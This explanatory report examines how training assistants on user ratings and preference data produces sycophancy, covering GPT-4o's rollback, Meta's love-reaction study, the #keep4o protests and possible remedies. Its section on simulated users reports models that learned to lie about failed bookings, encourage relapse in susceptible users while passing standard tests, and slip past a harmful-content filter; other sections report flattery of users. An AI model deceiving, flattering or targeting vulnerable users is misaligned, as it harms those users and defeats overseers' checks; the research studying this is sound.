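| The changes to feedback, memory and data each played a part | Early assessment of what "may have" happened |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

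OpenAI could have tested its explanation by retraining the model without the thumbs reward and changing nothing else, but neither account mentions such a test. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a sycophantic model can pass a large developer's checks, but weaker evidence that users' ratings made it sycophantic.

The checks included automated tests, which generally looked good, and an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it measured the model partly by thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

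The company doesn't explain why the feedback looked good in the small test but bad within days of the release. One possibility is that an average rating hid strong objections from a minority, and even a small minority of 500 million people can produce a lot of complaints.

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions on the Sunday night to limit the damage, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to give more weight to hands-on testers' judgments, and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B test looked good. It also said it would change its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That should help with flattery that users soon tire of, but not with users who stay satisfied because they are wrong about what the assistant is doing for them, like the Replika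 users who wrongly believed the app had improved their relationships.

### Training on love reactions

Meta trained and compared three versions of its general assistant that differed only in how strongly training rewarded "love reactions", the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). OpenAI's accounts include no comparison of this kind.

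Users gave a heart to about 0.1% of replies. The researchers chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. When the share of replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. But people who already like an assistant will both give hearts and return, so training it to earn more hearts might not make more people return.

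The team then trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had received a love reaction. They treated the rest as negative examples, although most users who are happy with a reply don't react at all. The reward model still predicted love reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in love reactions in A/B tests, but the model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

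All three versions were also trained on rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3), both based on annotators' judgements.

| | No love reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

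The 28% gain means hearts rose from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. The smaller gain is less certain than it looks because it barely passed the usual test of statistical significance. The calculation also treated every prompt as independent, although one user can send many prompts and give many hearts.

The assistant trained with the strongest love reward started saying goodbye when nobody was leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. The version with the weaker love reward didn't repeat itself, but it answered one greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a love reaction, because people tend to react at the end of a pleasant conversation. Both versions trained on love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up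 questions.

Chai's continuation label, which penalises goodbyes, has the opposite bias. Neither signal records when the user wanted to stop.

The love reward also made the assistant more cheerful and led it to use more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which are the uses most like those of companion apps. People in these conversations also gave many of the hearts in the training data, so their reactions may have influenced the tone of replies to people who only wanted help with practical tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet.

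Han and colleagues showed that rewarding approval can change an assistant's tone, lower its helpfulness score and produce a strange habit. They didn't measure sycophancy, so they didn't show that it makes an assistant agree with false claims. For future work, they suggest counting the love reward only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness, which should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not at the start.

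### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when users approve of replies that harm them. This is more dangerous than an unwanted "bye", which is easy to spot. Training a model on such feedback from real people would have been unethical, so the researchers simulated the users.

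They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, and a second language model estimated how each user would rate the replies. The researchers took the best- and worst-rated conversations and trained the model to write more replies like the former and fewer like the latter. Then they repeated the process with the updated model. They tried this in four settings:

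| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky step | The user taking the step and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
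| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

The researchers chose what the simulated users rewarded, so these results show how bad feedback affects a model but don't measure how often real users give it. Many people in a therapy-style chat would presumably rate an honest warning above encouragement to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, of whom as few as 2% were susceptible. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

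Suppose two people tell the assistant that they want to drink again after three months sober. One mentions that she makes her own decisions, and the other says he relies on the assistant for everything. If she approves of a warning and he approves of encouragement, the model earns the most approval by warning her and encouraging him to drink. It only has to detect some difference between the people who reward each reply, even if it doesn't recognize that he is vulnerable. The researchers found the same targeting when they no longer stated in the users' descriptions who was gullible.

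Such targeting is hard to detect from average scores. Even when every simulated user was susceptible, training often didn't change the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% were susceptible, its scores matched those of the original model. The model would have behaved well with an expert tester who seemed independent. Two percent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would have been 10 million people.

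Paid annotators make this kind of targeting harder, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general. It could also learn to target individuals if annotators chat with the model themselves, as some did for Meta's social chat models.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they added examples from publicly available safety datasets to the training data. Even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-style chats. But they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved.

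The second remedy was to use another language model to filter out harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings. The model then learned to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather, which the filter was less likely to recognise as harmful. In other settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations but let borderline ones through, and the model learned the harmful behaviour from those.

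Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying to therapy users. When it gave harmful advice, it almost always justified the advice as good for the user. That reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its reply, but it would make the problem harder to spot for anyone checking it for bad intentions.

The experiments used small models and conversations of one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the behaviour got no worse. Longer conversations would in principle give a model more chances to influence the user and learn what that user rewards, so companion-style chats might be riskier than the conversations tested.

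### How people rate flattering advice

Real people tend to approve of flattering advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often language models take the user's side in personal conflicts and how this affects the user. The first version of the study had 1,604 participants, and the version *Science* published in March 2026 had more than 2,400. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports much the same findings.

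The researchers first gave 11 models requests for advice, along with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. They chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. In one case that The Decoder describes, someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply said that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

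Stanford's article says the models endorsed users "49% more often than humans", which seems to be a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio. In the first version, people who gave general advice endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 47 points higher. On the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero because of how the researchers chose the posts, and the models' rate was 51%. The two gaps average 49 points.

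The study used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, so the thumbs reward that OpenAI added the following April can't have created GPT-4o's tendency to side with users, though it may have strengthened it. The tendency could have come from earlier training on human judgements or from the text the model first learned from. Williams and colleagues noted in 2024 that it was still unclear how much each of the two mattered.

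Cheng and colleagues then tested how agreeable replies affect people. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of the Reddit conflicts and read one reply, which said they were either right or wrong. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table uses results from the first version of the study to compare ratings from people who got agreeable replies with ratings from the rest.

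| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| I should apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| The replies were good | +9% | +9% |
| I trust the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| I trust the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| I would use it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

People gave higher ratings to the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise. A developer who trained on such ratings would teach the model to take the user's side.

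The experiment on people's own conflicts is weaker evidence that flattery damages judgement, because the researchers told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The gap between the groups therefore combines the effects of praise and blame. Participants may have preferred the agreeable chatbot only because the other one was unfair to them, and might have liked a balanced one best.

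The conflicts in that experiment were also deliberately ambiguous, so some participants who felt they had nothing to apologise for may have been right. The imagined conflicts partly avoid this problem, because Reddit users had agreed that the person was in the wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) takes another approach, measuring sycophancy at successive stages of training by giving a model the same dispute from each person's side. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong is probably flattering at least one of them.

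Participants described the two chatbots as objective about equally often, which is the most important result for training. If raters can't tell flattery from a fair assessment, their ratings can't train a reward model to distinguish the two. Cheng and colleagues suggest that making the flattery visible, for example with a warning, might change people's preferences. A developer could test this by having some annotators read the other person's side of the story before rating a reply.

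### The protests over GPT-4o

GPT-4o stayed agreeable enough after the April rollback to keep devoted users. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, many of them protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. By then, according to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

That percentage understates the demand for GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) points out that OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers. They also had to select it instead of the default. If 5% of users paid, for example, the 0.1% who used it would be 2% of those who could choose it. If ChatGPT still had at least 500 million users, 0.1% would be at least half a million people a day.

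Far fewer people protested publicly. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, averaging about ten posts each, and were most frequent around the final retirement.

About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping the model. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the style or quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two reasons. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model the posts were about, sorted the posts, so the exact shares are less reliable than the overall pattern.

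In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied the first nine days of the protest more closely. Two people read 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter", and added that plenty of smart people are unpleasant.

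Neither study can show how common these views were, because people who preferred GPT-5 or didn't care had little reason to use the hashtag. But the posts are good evidence that some people felt strongly. They kept explaining their preference for months, which takes more thought than pressing a heart. As with the Replika protests, the strength of their feelings doesn't show that the model was good for them.

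The protests also don't show that people wanted sycophancy. Many protesters missed GPT-4o's warmth, and a warm friend can still tell someone that their business plan won't work. Researchers could have tested whether protesters wanted warmth or agreement by showing them unlabelled replies that varied in each and asking which they preferred.

OpenAI says feedback from these users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company changed the models' personality and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. The settings suit a strong preference held by a small group, because people who want a warmer assistant can have one without changing it for everyone else. Changing the default personality affects all users, including those who were happy with GPT-5 and had no reason to post about it.

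### Sycophancy in 2026 models

OpenAI reduced sycophancy after GPT-4o, at least on its own test. Wizwand's benchmark table, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, lists a score of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. But independent tests of newer models from several companies still find a lot of sycophancy, and the amount depends heavily on the test.

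*FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in September, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 scenarios that invited sycophancy. Failure rates ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the eight models failed about half the time or more. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found rates of 11% for Google's Gemini models, 12% for OpenAI's GPT models, and 30–40% for three families of open models. The two studies used different scenarios and standards, so the gap doesn't mean that Gemini got worse.

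It is also unclear whether more capable models are less sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes early research which found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. But *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* found that among 12 later models, the more capable ones were less sycophantic. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), Google's Gemini models became slightly more sycophantic between versions 2.0 and 2.5, then returned to about the earlier level in version 3.0.

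*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the broadest comparison, tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. All of them gave more reasons for the user's position than against it, and newer models were no better or worse than older ones. This is a rough measure, because a sensible plan deserves more reasons for it than against it. But users are unlikely to have been right often enough to explain why all 102 models favored their positions.

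Developers can reduce sycophancy quite easily, but their models may then fail to offer validation when it is appropriate, for example to someone with good reason to be upset. *FIGS* tested eight models, and all of them became less sycophantic when told to put accuracy first. Under their normal instructions, seven of the eight failed to offer appropriate validation at most 5.5% of the time. With the instruction to be accurate, seven of the eight failed significantly more often across the full set of conversations. A developer who trained only against flattery could therefore end up with an assistant that is cold to people who need support.

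## Preference data from people who resemble companion users

OpenAI and Meta have trained general assistants directly on users' reactions, but much preference data comes from visitors to public websites and from paid annotators. Training on this data moves assistants further toward companion users' tastes when more of these visitors and annotators have similar tastes, and when those people supply a larger share of the data.

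### Who supplies the feedback

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can write a message, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Visitors can write about any subject, from a tax question to a love scene. Two other public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, each began with about a million conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes largely from the Arena's website, and WildChat from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. Neither contains votes, but a developer can generate new replies to the messages and have annotators compare them.

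Paid annotators usually have less freedom. PRISM, another dataset, paid people to rate replies from 21 models and encouraged them to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. For HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, annotators judged which of two replies was more helpful or, in a separate task, which was less harmful. Someone who talks to a Character.AI character every evening could do either job, but the instructions would give her little chance to show what she values in those conversations.

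Asking voters and annotators whether they use companion apps would be the most direct way to measure the overlap. The topics of their conversations are weaker evidence, but they suggest that the overlap is much larger on the public websites. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven preference datasets. In about 9% of the Arena comparisons studied, the two replies differed in whether they avoided sexual or intimate content. The share among all Arena votes must be lower, because the researchers first removed questions with a correct answer, such as maths and coding.

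WildChat has a similar skew. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), 16.7% of its Australian conversations were self-expression, a category that includes small talk, personal reflection and role-play. The comparable figure for ChatGPT worldwide, from OpenAI's data, was 7.5%. Some of the gap may come from differences between countries or years, but WildChat's free site may also attract people who would rather not have such chats on their own accounts.

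Some people treat ordinary assistants as companions, much as Replika's users treat Replika. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) followed users' conversations over time and found that ChatGPT acted mostly as an assistant or adviser. The companion role was less common but gradually grew, and its main topics were role-play (43%) and mental health (24%). *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found Claude users who had set up the assistant as a named husband, girlfriend or soulmate, with anniversaries and a shared history. Most of the strongly attached users were attached to the assistant itself, not to a fictional character.

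### Why the reported shares differ so much

Reported shares of role-play and companionship range from under 1% to more than half. The highest comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from apps and developers to hundreds of models. The 0.4% for ChatGPT comes from an OpenAI study, as reported in The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. The Claude figures come from Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) and *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026).

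| Service | What the figure counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Conversations about games and role-play | 0.4% | 2025 |
| ChatGPT | Self-expression of all kinds | 7.5% | Cited in September 2026 |
| Claude | Conversations for companionship or role-play | Under 0.5% | Spring 2025 |
| Claude | People asking what to do in their own lives | About 6% | March–April 2026 |
| OpenRouter, open models | Role-play, as a share of text processed | About 52% | May–November 2025 |
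| OpenRouter, all models | Programming, as a share of text processed | Over 50% | November 2025 |

The 52% covers only models that anyone can download. Those models handled about 30% of OpenRouter's traffic and about 58% of its role-play. Together, these figures imply that role-play made up roughly a quarter of all the text on OpenRouter, though they don't cover exactly the same months.

A quarter is still far more than 0.4%, and much of the difference comes from the unit of measurement. OpenRouter counts tokens, both those sent to a model and those the model generates. Each time a user replies to a character, the app normally sends the whole conversation again. If each turn adds 200 tokens, a two-turn question uses 600 tokens in total, while a 100-turn story uses about a million. If one conversation in 100 were such a story and the rest were two-turn questions, role-play would make up 1%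 of conversations and 94% of tokens.

The companies also exclude different data. Before counting, Anthropic removed requests for stories and fictional dialogue, as well as role-play chats in which the user sent fewer than four messages. It also trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role-play, which made up less than 0.1% of conversations. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), the company's usage data omits business and education accounts and Codex, its coding agent. Including them would lower the share of companionship further.

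OpenRouter's customers are different people, too. Some run role-play apps and are drawn to open models partly because those models have fewer content filters. About 15% of the role-play text was in an adult category. The category labels come from a 0.25% sample of requests, from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The software that assigned the labels read only the first 1,000 characters of each request. When a user chats with a fictional character, that opening text would often be the character's description, so a request for help with algebra might be counted as role-play.

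All of these figures describe what people use models for. For training, each use's share of the feedback matters more, and it can be very different from its share of usage. If 3% of an assistant's conversations were companionship, but the people in them rated replies five times as often as everyone else, they would supply 13% of the ratings.

### When 5% of people supply half the data

Heavy users supply a disproportionate share of the feedback even if everyone gives it at the same rate per message. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, of whom 50 send 200 messages a day and 950 send 10. The heavy users are 5% of the people, but they send 10,000 of the 19,500 daily messages, so they would give about 51% of the feedback.

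Now suppose each message yields one comparison between a warmer reply and a more matter-of-fact one. Heavy users prefer the warmer reply 80% of the time, and the rest prefer it 40% of the time. Pooling all the comparisons gives:

(10,000 × 0.8 + 9,500 × 0.4) / 19,500 = 60.5%

Counting each person equally gives:

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 42%

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the warmer reply scores 0.43 points higher when the data are pooled, but 0.32 points lower when averaged over people. A developer would therefore train the assistant to be warmer using the first method and less warm using the second, and the choice of method may just be a default in the code.

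Heavy users read half of the replies, so a developer who wants as many replies as possible to please their readers has a reason to pool the data rather than average over people. The table shows how often users would get the reply they prefer under three policies.

| Policy | Share of replies | Average over people |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer replies for everyone | 60.5% | 42% |
| Matter-of-fact replies for everyone | 39.5% | 58% |
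| Warmer for heavy users, matter-of-fact for the rest | 70.3% | 61% |

Treating the two groups differently works best on both counts. This conclusion assumes that heavy users choose what they would want on reflection, and the evidence from companion apps gives reason to doubt that.

The example also assumes that heavy users want something different, and there is some evidence that they do. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) compared participants in a month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT according to how much they used the chatbot. The share of casual conversation and small talk grew more with use than that of any other category. Some participants had been told what to talk about, so the pattern may differ among ordinary users.

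### Hidden context and the Borda count

In the example, the reward model's input doesn't include who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". This usually includes the annotator's identity and how she interpreted the instructions. It also includes the story a reply belongs to, if the developer has cut that story from the input.

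They proved that when developers fit Bradley-Terry scores to such data, the scores rank replies by Borda count, a well-known voting rule. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of beating the alternatives:

BC(a) = average over all replies b of P(a preferred to b)

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

Suppose a user tells her AI companion that she has had a terrible day, and annotators rank three possible replies. In the gushing reply, the companion says it has been waiting for her since morning. In the plain one, it offers sympathy and asks what happened, and in the curt one, it tells her to get some sleep. From best to worst, 60% of the annotators rank the replies gushing, plain, curt, and the other 40% rank them plain, curt, gushing.

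| Reply | Beats gushing | Beats plain | Beats curt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gushing | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Plain | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Curt | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most annotators prefer the gushing reply to the plain one, but the plain reply scores about 0.3 higher. If the developer had left out the curt reply, the gushing reply would have scored 0.4 higher than the plain one. The scores therefore depend on which other replies were in the data as well as on what people want.

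A Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The grant matters enormously to the few who need it, but the assistant learns to leave it out because every comparison counts equally.

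The same could happen with warmth. Suppose 80 of 100 people find the gushing reply slightly nicer than the plain one (+1 each), and the other 20 find that it draws them into a habit they hate (−10 each). The average effect is −1.2, but the comparisons alone would still favour the gushing reply by four to one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also proved that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every reply, the scores do rank replies by average benefit. Careless mistakes therefore matter less than consistent differences in taste, as with Meta's annotators.

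Borda voting also rewards exaggeration. Someone who wants a warmer assistant can gain influence by voting against every matter-of-fact reply, including the ones she found useful.

A developer can't tell why someone chose a reply if the data doesn't record who the person is or whether the conversation was part of a story. Suppose a user prefers "Don't go, I've missed you" to "Good night". She may like hearing that from anyone, or only from a jealous prince in a story. If the data recorded the story, the developer could distinguish these two cases in a single conversation. If it also recorded who she is, the developer could check whether she makes the same choice outside fiction.

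A reply often reveals its own context, which limits the damage when that context is missing. Movva and colleagues found that giving their method the user's message as well as the replies did not help it predict votes. They suggest that the replies already imply most of the relevant information. But some replies reveal little. A prince's speech usually mentions the castle, while a reply like "I've missed you" doesn't show who is speaking.

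### What existing preference data reward

Preference data can reward flattery. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed comparisons from HH-RLHF and found that annotators tended to favour replies that matched the user's stated views. People and reward models also sometimes chose a persuasive sycophantic reply over a correct one. But the researchers chose in advance which qualities to look for, so they may have missed others.

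Movva and colleagues instead used software to find the qualities. For each pair of replies, they turned both into lists of numbers that represent meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference using only a few of 32 possible features. A language model described each feature in words, based on examples, and a second model checked that the description fitted new pairs. Finally, the researchers estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning, after accounting for length.

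| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate role-play and descriptions | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
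| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 points |

Arena voters' dislike of replies that avoid intimacy looks like the companion users' complaints about filters. It stayed the same when the researchers removed every pair that contained a refusal, so refusals alone don't explain it. But many of these voters had presumably asked for a love scene and chose the model that wrote it. That preference is reasonable for love scenes, but it becomes a problem if the reward model also applies it to a teenager asking for advice about a crush.

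Community Alignment, another of the seven datasets, shows how such a mistake could happen. Replies that mentioned environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to what the user had asked. A reward model could easily learn to penalize mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant.

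The features describe correlations, and together they captured only about two-thirds of what an ordinary reward model could learn about the votes. A dataset also can't reveal a preference about something that never differs between paired replies. If both replies in every pair are equally warm, a developer who wants to know whether people prefer warmth has to create pairs that differ in it.

### Approval of conversations that may mislead

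Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They used Claude to look for three risks: that a conversation would distort the user's picture of reality, that the user would hand over moral judgements to the assistant, and that the user would let it make personal decisions and act for them. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote dozens of ready-to-send romantic messages, with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before sending them.

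Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which most resemble companionship, compared with under 1% of those about software.

To see whether users liked these conversations, the researchers analysed more than 500,000 others that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern changed when there were signs that the risk had become real:

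- Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-ups than average.
- Users who had acted on Claude's advice or moral judgements against their own values gave far fewer. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

People can lower their rating of advice they regret, but only after they notice that something went wrong. For example, someone who now believes that her colleagues are spying on her has no reason to take back her thumbs-up.

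These ratings can't show that people liked the risky replies because they were risky. Each rating covers a whole conversation, nobody saw an alternative reply, and users chose whether to rate. A person who gets a long, attentive answer about a breakup may be grateful for the attention rather than for the judgment of her ex.

The researchers also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models would favour such replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited them, generated 32 replies to each and used the reward model to pick the best reply from larger and larger sets. Picking from larger sets didn't make risky replies much more or less common. The reward model, which was trained on judgements of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, didn't favour these replies as the raters seemed to, but it didn't steer the selection away from them either.

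### Reasons to expect little transfer

That result supports the main argument against worrying about companion users' tastes, which is that most training doesn't simply copy what users like. Annotators follow written instructions, which seem to affect their ratings. Arena voters strongly disliked refusals, while HH-RLHF annotators, who judged harm as a separate task, tended to prefer replies that refused violent or illegal requests. Arena voters liked an informal tone, while PRISM's participants disliked it more than anything else the researchers compared across datasets. The two groups may have contained different people, but someone who enjoys a flippant chatbot at home can still rate it lower at work if the guidelines ask for a serious answer.

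Developers also rely less on human ratings than they used to. Sharma and colleagues note that training now often includes artificial examples based on a company's written principles, though human feedback remains central. Most people use assistants for practical things. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* describes ChatGPT as mainly a tool for finding information and making decisions. Software development, where warmth has little effect on whether the code runs, accounts for about 40% of Claude conversations.

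This argument is convincing for code but weaker for personal conversations, where there is often no correct answer for people to prefer over a pleasant one. A reward model can score millions of spreadsheets accurately and still have learned how to answer a lonely person mostly from people who like being flattered. Personal use may also be growing. *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (Axios, 2026) reports OpenAI data showing that the work-related share of messages on consumer ChatGPT fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025.

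### Caps and weights

The simplest remedy is to limit how much data each person can contribute. In the example with 1,000 users, a cap of 20 comparisons a day would reduce support for the warmer reply from 60.5% to 43.8%. Any cap below about 63 would reverse the pooled result.

The drawback is that a cap of 20 discards 9,000 of the 19,500 comparisons. A developer could instead keep them all and give each person the same total weight, but the weighted data would be only about as precise as 10,500 equally weighted comparisons. The loss could also be large in practice. When Anthropic took a random sample of a million Claude conversations in spring 2026 and filtered it for unique users, about 639,000 were left.

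A cap on votes per person also requires telling voters apart. A public website that doesn't ask visitors to log in can't easily tell one person with 200 votes from 200 people with one each. And the cap doesn't limit how many votes come from one kind of situation. If nine in ten voters vote mainly on love scenes, the data will still be mostly about love scenes.

### Separating role-play from advice

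Developers could train separate reward models for fiction and for advice. Experiments by Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest what this might achieve. They trained one reward model on HH-RLHF's helpfulness judgements, one on its harmlessness judgements and one on both. They tested how often each model gave the higher score to the more helpful reply to an ordinary request, and how often it gave the higher score to a harmful reply to a jailbreak, a message designed to get around a model's safety training.

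| Training data | Picks the more helpful reply | Prefers the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |

Each specialised model beat the combined one at its own task and did badly at the other. A role-play reward model would probably be just as bad at judging advice, so the system would have to detect whether it was handling role-play or advice.

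A character description at the start of a chat is a strong clue that the user wants role-play, so a system could often choose the right model from the start. But Anthropic found that long coaching and counselling conversations sometimes turned into companionship, even though the user had come for something else. A person may also tell a fictional healer about a real illness. Sending that whole conversation to the role-play model would be dangerous, but treating every mention of pain as real would spoil many stories.

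If nobody recorded the frame, developers can still look for signs that it matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each reply rather than one score. A wide range suggests that people disagree because of information the model wasn't given. In one version, judging each reply by the low end of its range cut the preference for harmful replies to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. This method would also penalize any reply that some people love and others hate, including an insult from a character whose users want to be insulted.

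### Asking later

People could rate a reply after they have seen its results. The low ratings from users who regretted their actions suggest that this would catch some bad advice. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm models' early lead in how engaging people found them shrank by more than half over a month of use.

However, delayed ratings are scarce. A company needs about 1,600 answers for each version of a model to detect a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of users who are glad they had a conversation. If 5% of people answer a question sent a week later, the company has to ask more than 30,000 people per version. A company with a large assistant can do that easily, but it would only learn how users rate each version as a whole. Training on such answers would require far more of them, and a way to work out which reply in a week of conversations made the difference.

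The people who answer may also be unusual, because someone who deleted the app in disgust won't reply, and neither will someone who got what she needed and forgot about it. Anthropic has proposed interviewing people after they receive guidance, which would reveal more about what happened but reach fewer people. None of this would help a user who still believes something false a week later.

### Trained judges and written principles

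Trained annotators can check facts, consider the other side of a quarrel and recognise flattery. A company can also have a language model grade replies against its written principles. Anthropic did this after finding sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all conversations in which people asked for guidance. Claude was more likely to give in when users argued with it, so Anthropic wrote artificial scenarios in which they did. Claude produced two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them.

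Anthropic then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved in other areas too. Anthropic changed many things between the two versions, so it doesn't claim the new training caused the improvement.

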